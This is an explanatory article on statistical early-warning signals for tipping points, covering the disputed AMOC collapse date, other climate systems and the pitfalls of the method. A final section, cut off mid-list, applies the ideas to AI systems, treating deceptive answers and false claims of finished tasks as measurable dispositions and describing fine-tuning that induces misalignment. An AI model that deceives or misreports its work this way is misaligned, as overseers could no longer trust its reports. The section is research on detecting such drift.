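A small error in the slope moves the estimated date by decades. The standard error of the 1995 recovery rate is about 0.29 per year, by a formula that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give for the autocorrelation. If the earlier rate is exact, a straight line through the two squared rates reaches zero in 2103 if the true 1995 rate was one standard error higher, and in 2033 if it was one standard error lower. This calculation uses only two points, and the real fit uses more of the data, but it shows why the uncertainty is lopsided,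 since the date moves later without limit as the slope flattens.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's other method fits the whole model to the record at once, without a sliding window. It gives 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109. To find this range, they generated 1,000 artificial records from the fitted model and repeated the estimate on each. The range therefore covers the effects of chance if the model is right, but not the possibility that the AMOC isn't approaching a fold. They acknowledge that other mechanisms would make the uncertainty larger.

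These figures are corrected from the ones published in July 2023, which were 2057 with a range of 2025 to 2095. The year 2025 made headlines around the world. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, explain that one step of their code partly used the previous month's observation instead of the current one, and that fixing this moved the estimate by eight years. The journal published their *Author Correction* in August 2025. The table also includes the figures from their April 2023 preprint and the corrected results for different ways of removing global warming from the fingerprint.

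| Version | Estimated year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| Published paper, July 2023 | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| Corrected paper | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Corrected, global change subtracted once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Corrected, global change subtracted three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

The choice of fingerprint mattered much more than the coding error. Subtracting the global change once instead of twice moves the estimated tipping point 58 years later, outside the original 95 per cent range.

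The date also depends on the pace of future change. A flight-test engineer plots damping against airspeed, which the pilot controls. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen didn't know how much fresh water was reaching the North Atlantic, so they plotted stability against time and assumed that the control parameter would keep changing at the same rate. Even a perfect measurement of the distance to the tipping point would give the wrong year if emissions sped up or slowed down.

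Their model also limits how early a warning can come. With 50-year windows, the rise in variance becomes clearly detectable about 59 years before the fold. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that point would take a window of about 75 years. From about 20 years before the fold, a chance disturbance would tip the AMOC, on average, in less than the 50 years the window covers. Variance is therefore a useful guide for only about four decades.

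### The dispute over the date

In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times for major parts of the Earth system from historical data. In April 2026, Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues replied directly to the AMOC forecast in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*. They tested the forecast with artificial data, other fingerprints and other temperature datasets, and identified four sources of uncertainty that it doesn't fully account for: the assumed fold, the statistical fit, the use of surface temperature to represent the AMOC, and changes in the underlying data. When all four are included, the possible tipping times extend several millennia into the future.

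Assuming that the tipping point is a fold can shift its estimated date by decades. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, notes that in several simple models the AMOC loses stability at a dangerous Hopf bifurcation before it reaches the fold. With the same temperature record, a straight line through the fitted rates for 1924 and 1995, which suits a Hopf bifurcation, reaches zero in about 2148. That is some 90 years later than the line through their squares, which suits a fold.

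The fingerprint may also be a poor guide to the AMOC's stability, since researchers chose it because it follows the current's strength. Lohmann points out that in several models even the volume of water the AMOC carries gives no early warning before the circulation collapses. Critical slowing down may appear mainly in some other combination of temperature, salt and flow that nobody has measured for long enough.

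Slower recovery also wouldn't necessarily mean a complete shutdown. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse*, Andrew Watson of the University of Exeter said the instability could instead be a sign of a less dramatic change, such as in where the water sinks. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also say they can't rule out a partial collapse.

Rietkerk and colleagues suggest asking how much a signal should change the probability that a tipping point is near. They illustrate this with two versions of a simple AMOC model, one approaching a fold and one weakening smoothly and reversibly. A moderate upward trend, with a Kendall's τ of 0.3, was about five times as likely in the smooth version. Someone who initially thought the smooth version twice as likely as the fold, and so gave a tipping point a 33 per cent probability, should lower that to about 9 per cent after seeing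 the trend. The numbers are arbitrary and don't apply to the real AMOC, but the example shows that a statistically significant "warning" can be evidence against a tipping point if the trend is more typical of a gradual change.

### Physical warning signs

Some researchers look for a signal in the feedback that could cause the collapse. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated the first AMOC collapse in the Community Earth System Model, a detailed climate model. They propose measuring how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. If it carries fresh water out of the Atlantic, a weaker AMOC leaves more fresh water there, which weakens it further. In their simulation, this freshwater transport reached a minimum before the collapse.

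Van Westen and colleagues compared the simulation with reanalyses, which combine observations with a model, and concluded that today's AMOC is on its way to tipping. They also found that the usual statistical signals in the simulation depended on which years before the collapse they analysed. The physical indicator is more clearly connected to the mechanism, but it comes from one simulated collapse. Rietkerk and colleagues say that researchers also need to know how likely the same signal is to appear under similar conditions when no collapse follows.

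The path of the Gulf Stream is a newer candidate. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a high-resolution ocean simulation in which the current jumped 219 kilometres north near Cape Hatteras within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend there since 1993, which van Westen and Dijkstra interpret as indirect evidence that the AMOC is already weakening. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that it has weakened.

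### How better measurements can look like lost stability

Long climate records combine measurements from different periods, and the later ones are usually more numerous and more accurate. Sailors in the 19th century measured the temperature of seawater they hauled up in buckets, while automatic buoys now take many of the measurements. These improvements can produce the same trends as critical slowing down.

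Filling gaps in the data is a particular problem because it can make both standard signals rise together. Rietkerk and colleagues give the example of EN4.2.1, a widely used ocean dataset that contains the 1971–2000 average wherever measurements are missing, usually in earlier periods.

Suppose the true monthly temperatures have a constant variance and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8. At first, ships measure the temperature in only half of the months, chosen at random, and the gaps are filled with the long-term average. The variance in the dataset is then half the true value, and the autocorrelation is only 0.4 because the filled-in months interrupt runs of similar readings. When ships later measure every month, the variance doubles and the autocorrelation rises to 0.8. The dataset would then show a strong warning signal even though the ocean had not changed.

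More accurate instruments, by contrast, raise the measured autocorrelation but lower the variance. If random measurement errors are as large as the real fluctuations, they double the variance and reduce the same autocorrelation of 0.8 to 0.4. If the variance of the errors then falls to a tenth of the real variance, the autocorrelation rises to 0.73 and the total variance falls by almost half. Averaging a growing number of measurement series has much the same effect. An analyst therefore has some reason to suspect the data when the two signals move in opposite directions, but even when they rise together, gap-filling may be the cause.

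The usual significance test doesn't solve this problem, because it uses artificial series whose properties stay constant. Rietkerk and colleagues recommend adding changes in coverage to those series.

Real disturbances can also produce misleading signals. Rietkerk and colleagues examined 150 years of a climate simulation that included the 1257 eruption of the Samalas volcano. The autocorrelation of air temperature rose significantly over 20 per cent of the Earth's surface, and the variance over 24 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent or so that might be expected by chance. But temperatures in neighbouring places tend to change together, and when the researchers allowed for this, the overall result was not significant.

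The strength of the random disturbances may change too. In *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024) simulated a system approaching a fold while the disturbances weakened to less than a third of their original strength. The autocorrelation rose as expected, but the variance could fall. They propose estimating the system's pull back to its resting state separately from the disturbances. This works well in their simulations. However, it needs frequent readings and can't recover information missing from the original measurements.

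### Greenland, the Amazon and the South American monsoon

In a review published in October 2025, Boers and colleagues examined the AMOC and three other systems. Observations suggest that all four have become less stable in recent decades, according to *Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements* (2025), the Planetary Security Initiative's summary of the review. The review concludes that they have moved toward thresholds they may cross if warming continues unchecked.

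**Greenland's ice sheet** loses height as it melts, which exposes its surface to warmer air and speeds up the melting. In 2021, Boers and Martin Rypdal reported critical slowing down in its western part. Rietkerk and colleagues caution that melt layers in ice cores record only temperatures above the melting point. As the climate warms, more of the normal fluctuations cross that point and leave a trace, so variance and autocorrelation can rise without any loss of stability. It's also unclear what state the ice sheet would tip into. In simulations Lohmann describes, it has stable states in which only the northern or only the southern part survives.

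**The Amazon rainforest** returns much of its rain to the air as moisture that can fall again farther inland, so losing trees can reduce the rain that the remaining trees need. Chris Boulton, Timothy Lenton and Boers reported that the forest has lost resilience markedly since the early 2000s. Rietkerk and colleagues note that the loss seems to be associated with drought and human disturbance, which gives it a plausible biological cause. A forest this large might still decline region by region instead of collapsing all at once.

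**The South American monsoon** brings much of the continent's summer rain. The evidence here is harder to interpret because, as Lohmann points out, rainfall variability has increased in some regions and decreased in others nearby.

The four results are not fully independent because the systems influence one another through the air and the ocean. According to the review, slowing in one system can cause a false signal in another. These links can also hide a real loss of stability, or let one system's collapse tip another with little warning.

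### What specialists accept in 2026

Many specialists accept that at least some records show signs of declining stability. Boers helped find several of these signs, and he also co-wrote the 2026 reply that rejects the AMOC date. The two positions are compatible because a system's recovery rate can fall for decades without showing how much farther it has to fall.

Researchers still disagree about how strong the signs are. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues that observations and models both indicate an approaching tipping point. Lohmann, however, calls the current observational evidence highly uncertain, partly because variability has risen in some parts of the ocean and fallen in others nearby. Lohmann doubts that anyone can yet distinguish an approaching large-scale collapse from a gradual, reversible change with enough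 certainty to be useful.

Climate models don't settle the matter either. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, published in June 2026, reports a consensus among them that the AMOC will weaken until 2100. None of the latest-generation models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessed in 2021 showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the panel lowered its confidence that no such collapse will happen from high to medium. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen argue that such models tend to make the AMOC too stable. In some current models the AMOC collapses within the next two centuries, but researchers have also found new mechanisms that should stabilise it.

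Lohmann recommends treating a statistical signal as one of several lines of evidence. Researchers would first use realistic models to find out which measurements should change before a collapse, then check that these fit the physical feedback, and only then look for the change in observations. Rietkerk and colleagues add that governments shouldn't wait for this work to finish, because the consequences of a collapse would be so severe that even a low probability of one could justify raising the alarm.

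## When does a threshold arrive without warning, or a warning without a threshold?

Early-warning signals depend on a system recovering more slowly from disturbances before it changes. They can miss a change that happens without this slowing, or one where the slowing occurs in a variable that nobody measures. False alarms can occur when the disturbances become stronger or more persistent, or when the slowing leads only to a smooth, reversible change.

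### Chance disturbances

In noise-induced tipping, a chance disturbance pushes a system out of a state that is still stable, like a ball knocked out of a bowl that hasn't flattened.

The risk depends on the strength of the disturbances as well as on the recovery rate. In the earlier example, x' = m − x², with noise of strength s, a standard approximation for the average wait before a jump is:

(π/√m) exp(8m√m / (3s²))

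At m = 1, the recovery rate is 2 whether the noise level s is 0.5 or 0.7, and the autocorrelation is also the same in both cases. But the average wait before the system tips is about 135,000 time units at s = 0.5 and only about 700 at s = 0.7. The variance only doubles, so it would give an observer little warning that the risk is almost 200 times as high.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations in which individuals are born and die at random. Populations that fell below a critical size tended to shrink until they died out. All the parameters were held constant, so no threshold was approaching, yet 266 of the populations collapsed within 50,000 time units.

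An observer who knows the recovery rate and the strength of the noise can still estimate how likely a jump is, but not when it will happen. Morr and colleagues point out that estimating the noise separately helps in working out the average wait before a jump.

### Conditions that change too fast

In rate-induced tipping, a system jumps because its resting state moves faster than the system can follow. The same change in conditions would be harmless if it happened more slowly.

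Suppose the resting state moves upward at speed c:

x' = 1 − (x − ct)²

The stable state is at ct + 1, and the edge beyond which the system escapes is at ct − 1. If conditions were frozen at any moment, the recovery rate would be 2. But the system lags behind the moving stable state. Its position relative to the moving frame, y = x − ct, follows y' = 1 − c − y². If c is below 1, y settles at √(1 − c) and the system follows the stable state at a steady distance. If c stays above 1, y has no steady value and the system eventually falls past the edge.

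If the resting state moves at a speed of 1.5, a system that starts in its stable state crosses the edge after 2.7 time units, when the resting state has moved by about 4. If the resting state moved the same distance at half that speed, the system would not cross the edge.

Ritchie and Sieber (2015) studied a noisy system of this kind in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*. They found that the variance and autocorrelation rise, but only some time after the resting state is moving fastest. In the example, one reason for the delay is that small disturbances around the lagging path shrink at rate 2y, which reaches zero only 1.35 time units after the fast movement begins. The system crosses the edge 1.35 time units later, which is far too soon to collect a window of readings.

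Rodal, Krumscheid and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models*, conclude that the usual indicators might not detect rate-induced tipping before it happens. They cite work by Lohmann and Ditlevsen in which the AMOC could tip this way before reaching its fold. Lohmann and Ditlevsen could not identify precisely how fast an increase in fresh water becomes dangerous, because the climate is chaotic.

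Fast change can also hide the warning signs of an ordinary fold. Clarke and colleagues compared simulated systems in which the control parameter rose to 90 per cent of its threshold value with others in which it stayed constant. They varied the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which conditions changed. Variance and autocorrelation, measured in sliding windows, could distinguish the two groups only when this ratio was below about 0.1, or below 0.01 if the window was poorly chosen.

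For conditions that change over 50 years, Clarke and colleagues estimate the ratio at 0.3 to 6 for the AMOC, 1 to 4 for the Amazon and 20 to 300 for Greenland's ice sheet. These estimates cast doubt on the usual signals in all three systems, where researchers have reported slowing, but they are crude and depend on which process determines the response time. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted a recovery time of four to six months to their AMOC fingerprint, which would give a ratio of about 0.01. The signal would then be measurable, but it might come from a faster process than the one through which the AMOC would collapse.

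Comparing many places at the same moment can partly solve the problem, because it doesn't require a long window. In the simulations, the variance across ten locations was still somewhat useful as a warning at a ratio of about 1. It also gave fewer false alarms than the sliding windows when the researchers moved the system away from its fold. But the locations must fluctuate largely independently, so Clarke and colleagues consider the method more promising for forests than for ocean currents.

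### Oscillating and chaotic states

The usual theory describes a system that returns to a resting value, but some systems never settle. Animal populations, for instance, can rise and fall in regular cycles, or fluctuate chaotically without repeating a pattern. In a chaotic system, small disturbances already grow even though the system stays within certain limits, so an observer can't use the start of such growth as a warning.

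Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, describe the results of the few earlier simulations as contradictory. In 2010, Hastings and Wysham found no clear, reliable change in variance or skewness before several transitions between chaotic states. Carpenter and Brock found strong signals in a similar model, but they looked at spatial patterns across the whole system instead of individual patches.

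Evers and colleagues simulated four competing species and changed the strength of competition to produce 16 transitions. They added no random disturbances, so any signal had to come from the populations' own dynamics. For comparison, they ran the same model with constant competition.

Many indicators worked almost perfectly for about a third of the transitions. The sudden destruction of a chaotic state was remarkably easy to anticipate, although theory predicts no critical slowing down before it. Evers and colleagues suggest that indicators can work without slowing because the size, shape and frequencies of the motion change before the transition.

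Period doubling was harder to anticipate. In this transition, a regular cycle starts to alternate between two slightly different versions, so the full pattern takes twice as long to repeat. Theory predicts slowing before it happens, but a little measurement noise hid the signs when the cycle was already complicated. The most consistent indicator was the height of the tallest peak in the frequency spectrum, which worked for nearly all the transitions.

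The indicators used far more data than most field ecologists could collect. Each run had 100 settings for the baseline and 100 for the approach to the transition, with 1,000 time units at nearly every setting. The results show that the populations' motion can contain a warning, but not that anyone could find it in 17 yearly plankton counts.

### Measuring the wrong variable

Near a fold, recovery slows mainly in one combination of a system's variables. If that combination contributes 1 per cent of the variance an observer measures, a tenfold rise in its variance increases the measured variance by only 9 per cent.

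Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, use a model with two variables, x and y, to demonstrate the problem. They predicted the tipping time by extrapolating the squared recovery rate to zero, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did for the AMOC. Measurements of x + y gave an accurate time once the fold was fairly close, but early measurements of y alone gave one that was far too late. Measurements of x − y allowed no prediction before a chance disturbance would have tipped the system. The prediction for the same system depended on what was measured, which is another reason to distrust an AMOC date based on one fingerprint.

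Monitoring the variable that fluctuates most can miss an approaching threshold. In a plankton model that Morr and colleagues simulated, standard methods select the predator, whose recovery hardly changes as the threshold approaches. The prey recovers more slowly, but its variance falls because the random disturbances are proportional to its shrinking population.

Lohmann and Gottwald propose a way to find the right combination of variables from data. Their method links moments when the system was in similar states, defines a random walk along these links, and finds the combination that changes most slowly during the walk.

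They tested this on a global ocean model with almost a million variables, using four 33,000-year simulations, each with a different constant input of meltwater. Only a small set of variables, all describing the deep ocean, showed a significant rise in variance before the AMOC collapsed. Between the first simulation and the last, variance grew twelvefold in the best single variable, salinity in the deep North Atlantic, and 21-fold in the pattern that the method found.

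But the pattern tied to the collapse became the slowest one only in the simulation with 0.3557 million cubic metres of meltwater per second, just below the threshold of about 0.36 at which the AMOC collapses. Farther from the threshold, the slowest pattern was an unrelated cooling of the deep ocean that began in the Southern Ocean. Lohmann and Gottwald warn that a reliable signal may appear only when the risk of a chance jump is already substantial. Engineers face a similar problem with explosive flutter, where damping may not fall until almost no safety margin is left.

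### Stronger or more persistent noise

A change in the disturbances can look like a loss of stability or hide one. The table applies the formulas for a system that recovers without oscillating, with readings one time unit apart.

| Situation | Recovery rate k | Noise s² | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Stronger noise | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
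| Slower recovery | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Slower recovery, weaker noise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

Stronger noise and slower recovery each double the variance. In the last row, the variance falls by half even though the system recovers half as fast.

Morr and colleagues separate the two effects by looking at what the system does immediately after each reading. They collect all the readings near a given value x and calculate two averages over the next short interval d:

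pull at x = average change / d

noise at x = average squared change / d

Near the resting value, the pull changes with x at a slope of −k. If k is 1, a reading 0.2 above the resting value drops by an average of about 0.02 over the next 0.1 time units. Stronger noise makes the individual changes vary more but doesn't alter their average. The squared changes grow, so the analyst can tell that the noise is responsible.

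In their simulated fold, Morr and colleagues used windows of 1,000 readings covering 100 time units. The estimated recovery rate fell clearly from the start to the end of the record, even where the variance was misleading. The estimate was somewhat inaccurate because the readings were 0.1 time units apart, but this did not affect the trend.

This method assumes that each random push is independent of the last. Real disturbances often persist, as when one warm day follows another. Suppose k is still 1, but the outside disturbance takes one time unit to shrink to 37 per cent. The autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.74, which an analyst would convert to a recovery rate of 0.31. With readings every 0.1 time units, the average-change method would give a worse estimate, about 0.05, because the disturbance that displaced the system is usually still pushing in the same direction and almost cancels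 the pull back towards equilibrium.

An analyst therefore also has to estimate the persistence of the noise, and Morr and colleagues point to extensions of the theory that do this. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) lists correlated noise among the reasons the signals performed poorly in honeybee hives.

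### Slowing down before a harmless change

Sometimes the recovery rate really does fall, but the system never jumps. Compare two systems that differ in a single sign:

smooth: x' = m − 0.1x − x³

abrupt: x' = m + 0.1x − x³

As m rises from −1 to 1, the stable state of the first system moves smoothly from about −0.97 to 0.97. The second system reaches a fold at m = 0.012 and jumps. The table gives both systems' recovery rates as m approaches that value.

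| m | Smooth system | Abrupt system |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.90 | 3.10 |
| −0.1 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At all three points, the system that will never jump recovers more slowly. Its recovery rate has fallen by 97 per cent at m = 0, so an observer there could reasonably expect a collapse, but recovery speeds up again beyond that point.

Crossing a real threshold can also be harmless, as in a safe Hopf bifurcation. Evers and colleagues also classify period doubling as safe, although critical slowing down precedes it. To tell whether a change will be abrupt, an observer needs to know the mechanism or have evidence that the system can have two states under the same conditions.

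### The prosecutor's fallacy

Many tests of early-warning signals start with a collapse and examine the record before it. Boettiger and Hastings compare the resulting error to one made in a California court case, People v. Collins. An expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. In a city of millions, several people might match, so a small chance that an innocent person matches doesn't mean a person who matches is probably guilty.

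A chance collapse may be very unlikely in any one system at any one time. But a researcher who searches a long history for collapses will find some that happened by chance, and the way they unfold can look like a warning signal.

Boettiger and Hastings tested this with the 266 simulated populations that had collapsed by chance. For each population, they kept 500 readings ending just before the collapse, while it was still above its critical size. They then calculated variance and autocorrelation in windows half as long as the record. Many of the collapsed populations showed much stronger upward trends in these measures than surviving populations from the same simulation, although none of the collapsed populations was losing stability.

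A population far below its normal size tends to grow back, so it can reach the critical size by chance only if it suffers a run of losses in quick succession. Readings during this run resemble their neighbours and lie far from the average, so they raise the autocorrelation and variance in the last windows before the collapse. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large excursion has this effect, whether or not it ends in a collapse.

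Cutting the records off earlier isn't a good solution, because the analyst doesn't know where the fatal run began, and if the system really is approaching a threshold, an earlier cut would remove some of the signal.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an equation for a system approaching a fold to each of the 266 records and found no significant approach in any of them. This more specific test was less prone to error than a general search for rising trends, but they caution that the same bias may still affect it.

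The fallacy weakens the evidence from ancient climate shifts because researchers selected those records for their jumps in climate. Experiments with many copies of a system, such as the yeast cultures, avoid the fallacy if researchers include every copy regardless of the outcome.

Proverbio and colleagues compared honeybee colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived. The hives' temperature records showed trends that looked like critical slowing down, but these were poor predictors of which colonies would collapse. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still only modestly useful.

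Their mathematical models of a colony suggest why the average might do as well. As more foraging bees die, the stable colony size shrinks continuously to zero, as in the transcritical bifurcation described earlier for water fleas, so the decline is already visible in the colony's size. Hive temperature is an imperfect measure of that size, and detecting the signals would take longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have.

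### Rare thresholds and false alarms

Even a test that researchers have checked on a fair sample can give mostly false alarms if few systems are near a threshold. Suppose that 5 per cent of lakes are close to one, and that a test catches 80 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 lakes:

| | Near a threshold | Not near a threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
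| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are right, or about 30 per cent. If half the lakes were near a threshold, 89 per cent of the same test's alarms would be right. This problem depends on how common thresholds are where people use the signal, while the prosecutor's fallacy concerns how researchers choose the records they test it on.

An alarm can still be useful because it raises the probability of a nearby threshold from 5 to 30 per cent, which may justify a closer look at the lake. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 1 per cent.

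Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching the last few thresholds. If the test caught every threshold but still flagged 10 per cent of the other lakes, 34 per cent of its alarms would be right. If it caught 80 per cent and flagged only 2 per cent of the others, 68 per cent would be right.

Repeated monitoring makes false alarms more likely. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent per check, a healthy lake has a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks. A manager who checks often therefore needs a stricter alarm level, which will miss more real thresholds.

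*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) proposes plotting a signal's hit rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible alarm level before using the signal. The plot shows whether the available data could support a useful warning. Even when a system behaves exactly as the theory assumes, it can be difficult to reliably detect its approach to a threshold from variance or autocorrelation.

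### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Some researchers hope machine learning can find better warning signals than variance and autocorrelation. George and colleagues say most machine-learning methods don't depend on a particular model of the system, so they can predict some transitions that occur without prior critical slowing down.

In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on records simulated from randomly generated equations. Some of the simulated systems were approaching a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation, and others were not. The researchers expected the network to work on unfamiliar systems because very different systems behave in the same few ways near a bifurcation. They reported that it did better than variance and autocorrelation on models and real records outside its training data, and that it could identify the kind of bifurcation ahead.

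A classifier helps answer some of the objections. It can combine several weak signs, and if it identifies the kind of bifurcation, the observer knows whether to extrapolate the recovery rate or its square. But the similarity between systems holds only close to a bifurcation, so a lake far from one may have little in common with a simulated equation.

EWSNet, the network in the lake survey by O'Brien and colleagues, did much worse on unfamiliar systems. On monthly data, its unscaled version had a hit rate of 92 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 80 per cent. At those rates, if 5 per cent of lakes were near a threshold, fewer than 6 per cent of its alarms would be right, so a manager would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

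Nobody had adapted the network to lakes, so this result can't be generalized to all classifiers. It does show that good results in simulations may not carry over to real records. Persistent weather, gaps in the data and smooth changes can all resemble an approaching threshold, and a classifier trained without examples of them has had no chance to learn the difference.

A classifier's probabilities also depend on the mix of examples in its training data. Suppose half the training records approach a threshold, and the classifier's probabilities are accurate for that mix. If it gives a lake an 80 per cent chance of being near a threshold, but only 5 per cent of real lakes are, the correct probability is about 17 per cent.

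Newer methods try to cover more kinds of tipping. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) uses indicators based partly on small neural networks and compares them with variance and autocorrelation in simulated systems. Its version for rate-induced tipping accounts for the changing control parameter. This makes sense because the danger comes from the speed of the change, which an observer may be able to measure directly. When a system jumps purely by chance under constant conditions, there is no gradual loss of stability for even an ideal classifier to detect.

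### When the signals are informative

Proverbio and colleagues separate three questions: whether a system can have the kind of transition that slowing precedes, whether the available measurements can reveal the slowing, and whether the result is specific and early enough to be useful. In practice, a system has to meet several conditions:

- It loses stability gradually as a control parameter changes. A model or an experiment should support this before anyone interprets a trend as a warning.
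- Its conditions change slowly compared with its recovery. In the simulations by Clarke and colleagues, the system had to respond at least ten times as fast as its conditions changed.
- Random disturbances are large enough to measure but too small to tip the system well before the threshold.
- The measured variable takes part in the slow recovery, and no unrelated slow process dominates it.
- Readings are closer together than the recovery time, and each window covers many recovery times.
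- The strength and persistence of the disturbances stay the same, as do the instruments and the coverage of the data. Otherwise, the observer needs a way to measure these changes separately.
- Evidence other than the slowing itself, such as a known feedback or two states under the same conditions, suggests that the change would be abrupt.
- Researchers have measured the false-alarm rate on similar systems that did not collapse, and have a rough idea of how common thresholds are among the systems they monitor.
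- The signal appears early enough for someone to act, and predicts the change better than the system's average state does.

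## What would play the part of damping in an AI system?

Engineers can time how long a wing takes to stop shaking because the wing comes to rest on its own. Once a language model has finished training, its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. If someone asks it the same question in a thousand new conversations, each answer is an independent draw. A strange answer in one conversation doesn't affect the next, so there is no recovery to time. A model can have a recovery rate only while its weights are changing during training or the text it responds to is changing during a conversation.

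### Turning a disposition into a number

The simplest measure of a disposition is how often a behaviour occurs across a fixed set of situations. To measure how readily a model deceives, researchers could write 500 prompts that give it an opportunity to deceive someone and have people or another model judge its answers. The share of deceptive answers, p, is the order parameter, the single quantity that summarises which state the system is in. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, similarly define their alignment score as the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer to a prompt drawn from a chosen distribution.

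Percentages are an awkward scale for measuring recovery. Huang and colleagues show that a small push to a model's outputs changes the chance p of an acceptable answer in proportion to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. A push that raises a rate from 50 to 62 per cent would raise a rate of 1 per cent to only 1.6 per cent. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by 0.5 in both cases, so they are a better scale for comparing disturbances at different values of p.

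### What could carry a model toward a threshold?

An aircraft's control parameter is airspeed. In an AI system, at least four quantities could be the control parameter, and "recovery" means something different for each.

| Control parameter | State | Disturbance | Recovery | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in one training run | Weights, summarised by p | Random choice of examples, or a dose of contrary training | Steps of ordinary training until p returns | One per saved checkpoint |
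| Share of harmful examples in the data | p after training has settled | The same | The same, with the share held fixed | One set of runs per share |
| Size or capability of successive models | p of each finished model | A dose of contrary training for each model | Steps until that model's p returns | One per model, often fewer than ten |
| Length of a conversation or task | Behaviour given the text so far | A conflicting instruction or a reminder | Turns until behaviour returns | One per turn |

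**Training steps** are the easiest to count, but a change can take very few of them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes existing models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on insecure computer code. They were still aligned if training stopped at step 8, but were misaligned on unrelated questions after 40 steps. Even testing the models at every step would give only 32 measurements between those two points.

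The number of training steps is also an odd control parameter, because it measures time rather than conditions. If the training data stay the same throughout, a model that becomes misaligned may never have been at equilibrium under those data. The theory of critical slowing down describes a ball resting in a valley that flattens, whereas this model would be like a ball rolling into another valley.

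The share of harmful examples avoids this problem because researchers can hold it fixed, as the yeast researchers did with the dilution factor. They could train several copies of a model at each share until p settled, then repeat this with a model that already misbehaved. If the two starting points led to different values of p at the same share, the model would have two states under the same conditions, which would be evidence of a fold. Testing eleven shares with five copies from each starting point would take 110 training runs.

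**Successive models** don't pass disturbances on to one another, because a developer that trains a larger model from scratch starts with new random weights. Researchers would have to disturb each model separately and compare the recovery rates. The models usually also differ in their data and training methods, so this is more like comparing several aircraft designs than flying one aircraft at several speeds.

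**Conversation length** is the only one of the four for which the weights can stay fixed. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared a model's predicted words with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that had the user's original goal. They called the difference at each turn D and fitted the equation:

change in D = a + bD + noise

If b is negative, D tends to return to a resting level of −a/b. Each turn multiplies a deviation from that level by 1 + b, so 1 + b is the lag-1 autocorrelation and the recovery rate is −ln(1 + b) per turn. A deviation halves in one turn when b is −0.5 and in 6.6 turns when b is −0.1. Climate scientists use the same regression on temperature records.

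One of Dongre and colleagues' tasks lasted only eight turns, which is too short to measure slow recovery in a single conversation. With eight readings, a standard approximation for the bias in such regressions gives an average b of about −0.6 even when the readings wander at random, with no pull toward any level. Pooling many conversations reduces this bias. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish the drift they measured, in which a model loses track of the context, from a change in the model's values.

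The timescale can be even shorter. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines alarms within a single answer and counts an alarm as a warning only if it comes before the failure begins. An alarm that catches nearly every failure can still come too late in most cases.

### Disturbing a model and timing its return

A hypothetical test could apply the flight-test engineers' active method to a fine-tuning run. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for 1,000 steps on mostly honest examples, while the share of examples that reward false claims of success slowly rises. The disposition of interest is how often the model claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. Its rate is 2 per cent at steps 200, 400 and 600, so an ordinary evaluation shows no change. At each of these checkpoints, the developer would:

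1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy for a few steps on examples of false claims, using the same small dose at every checkpoint, and give the other copy the same number of steps on the current mixture.
3. Train both copies on the current mixture, with the same examples in the same order and a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each step.
4. Measure the gap between the copies' log-odds every few steps until it closes.

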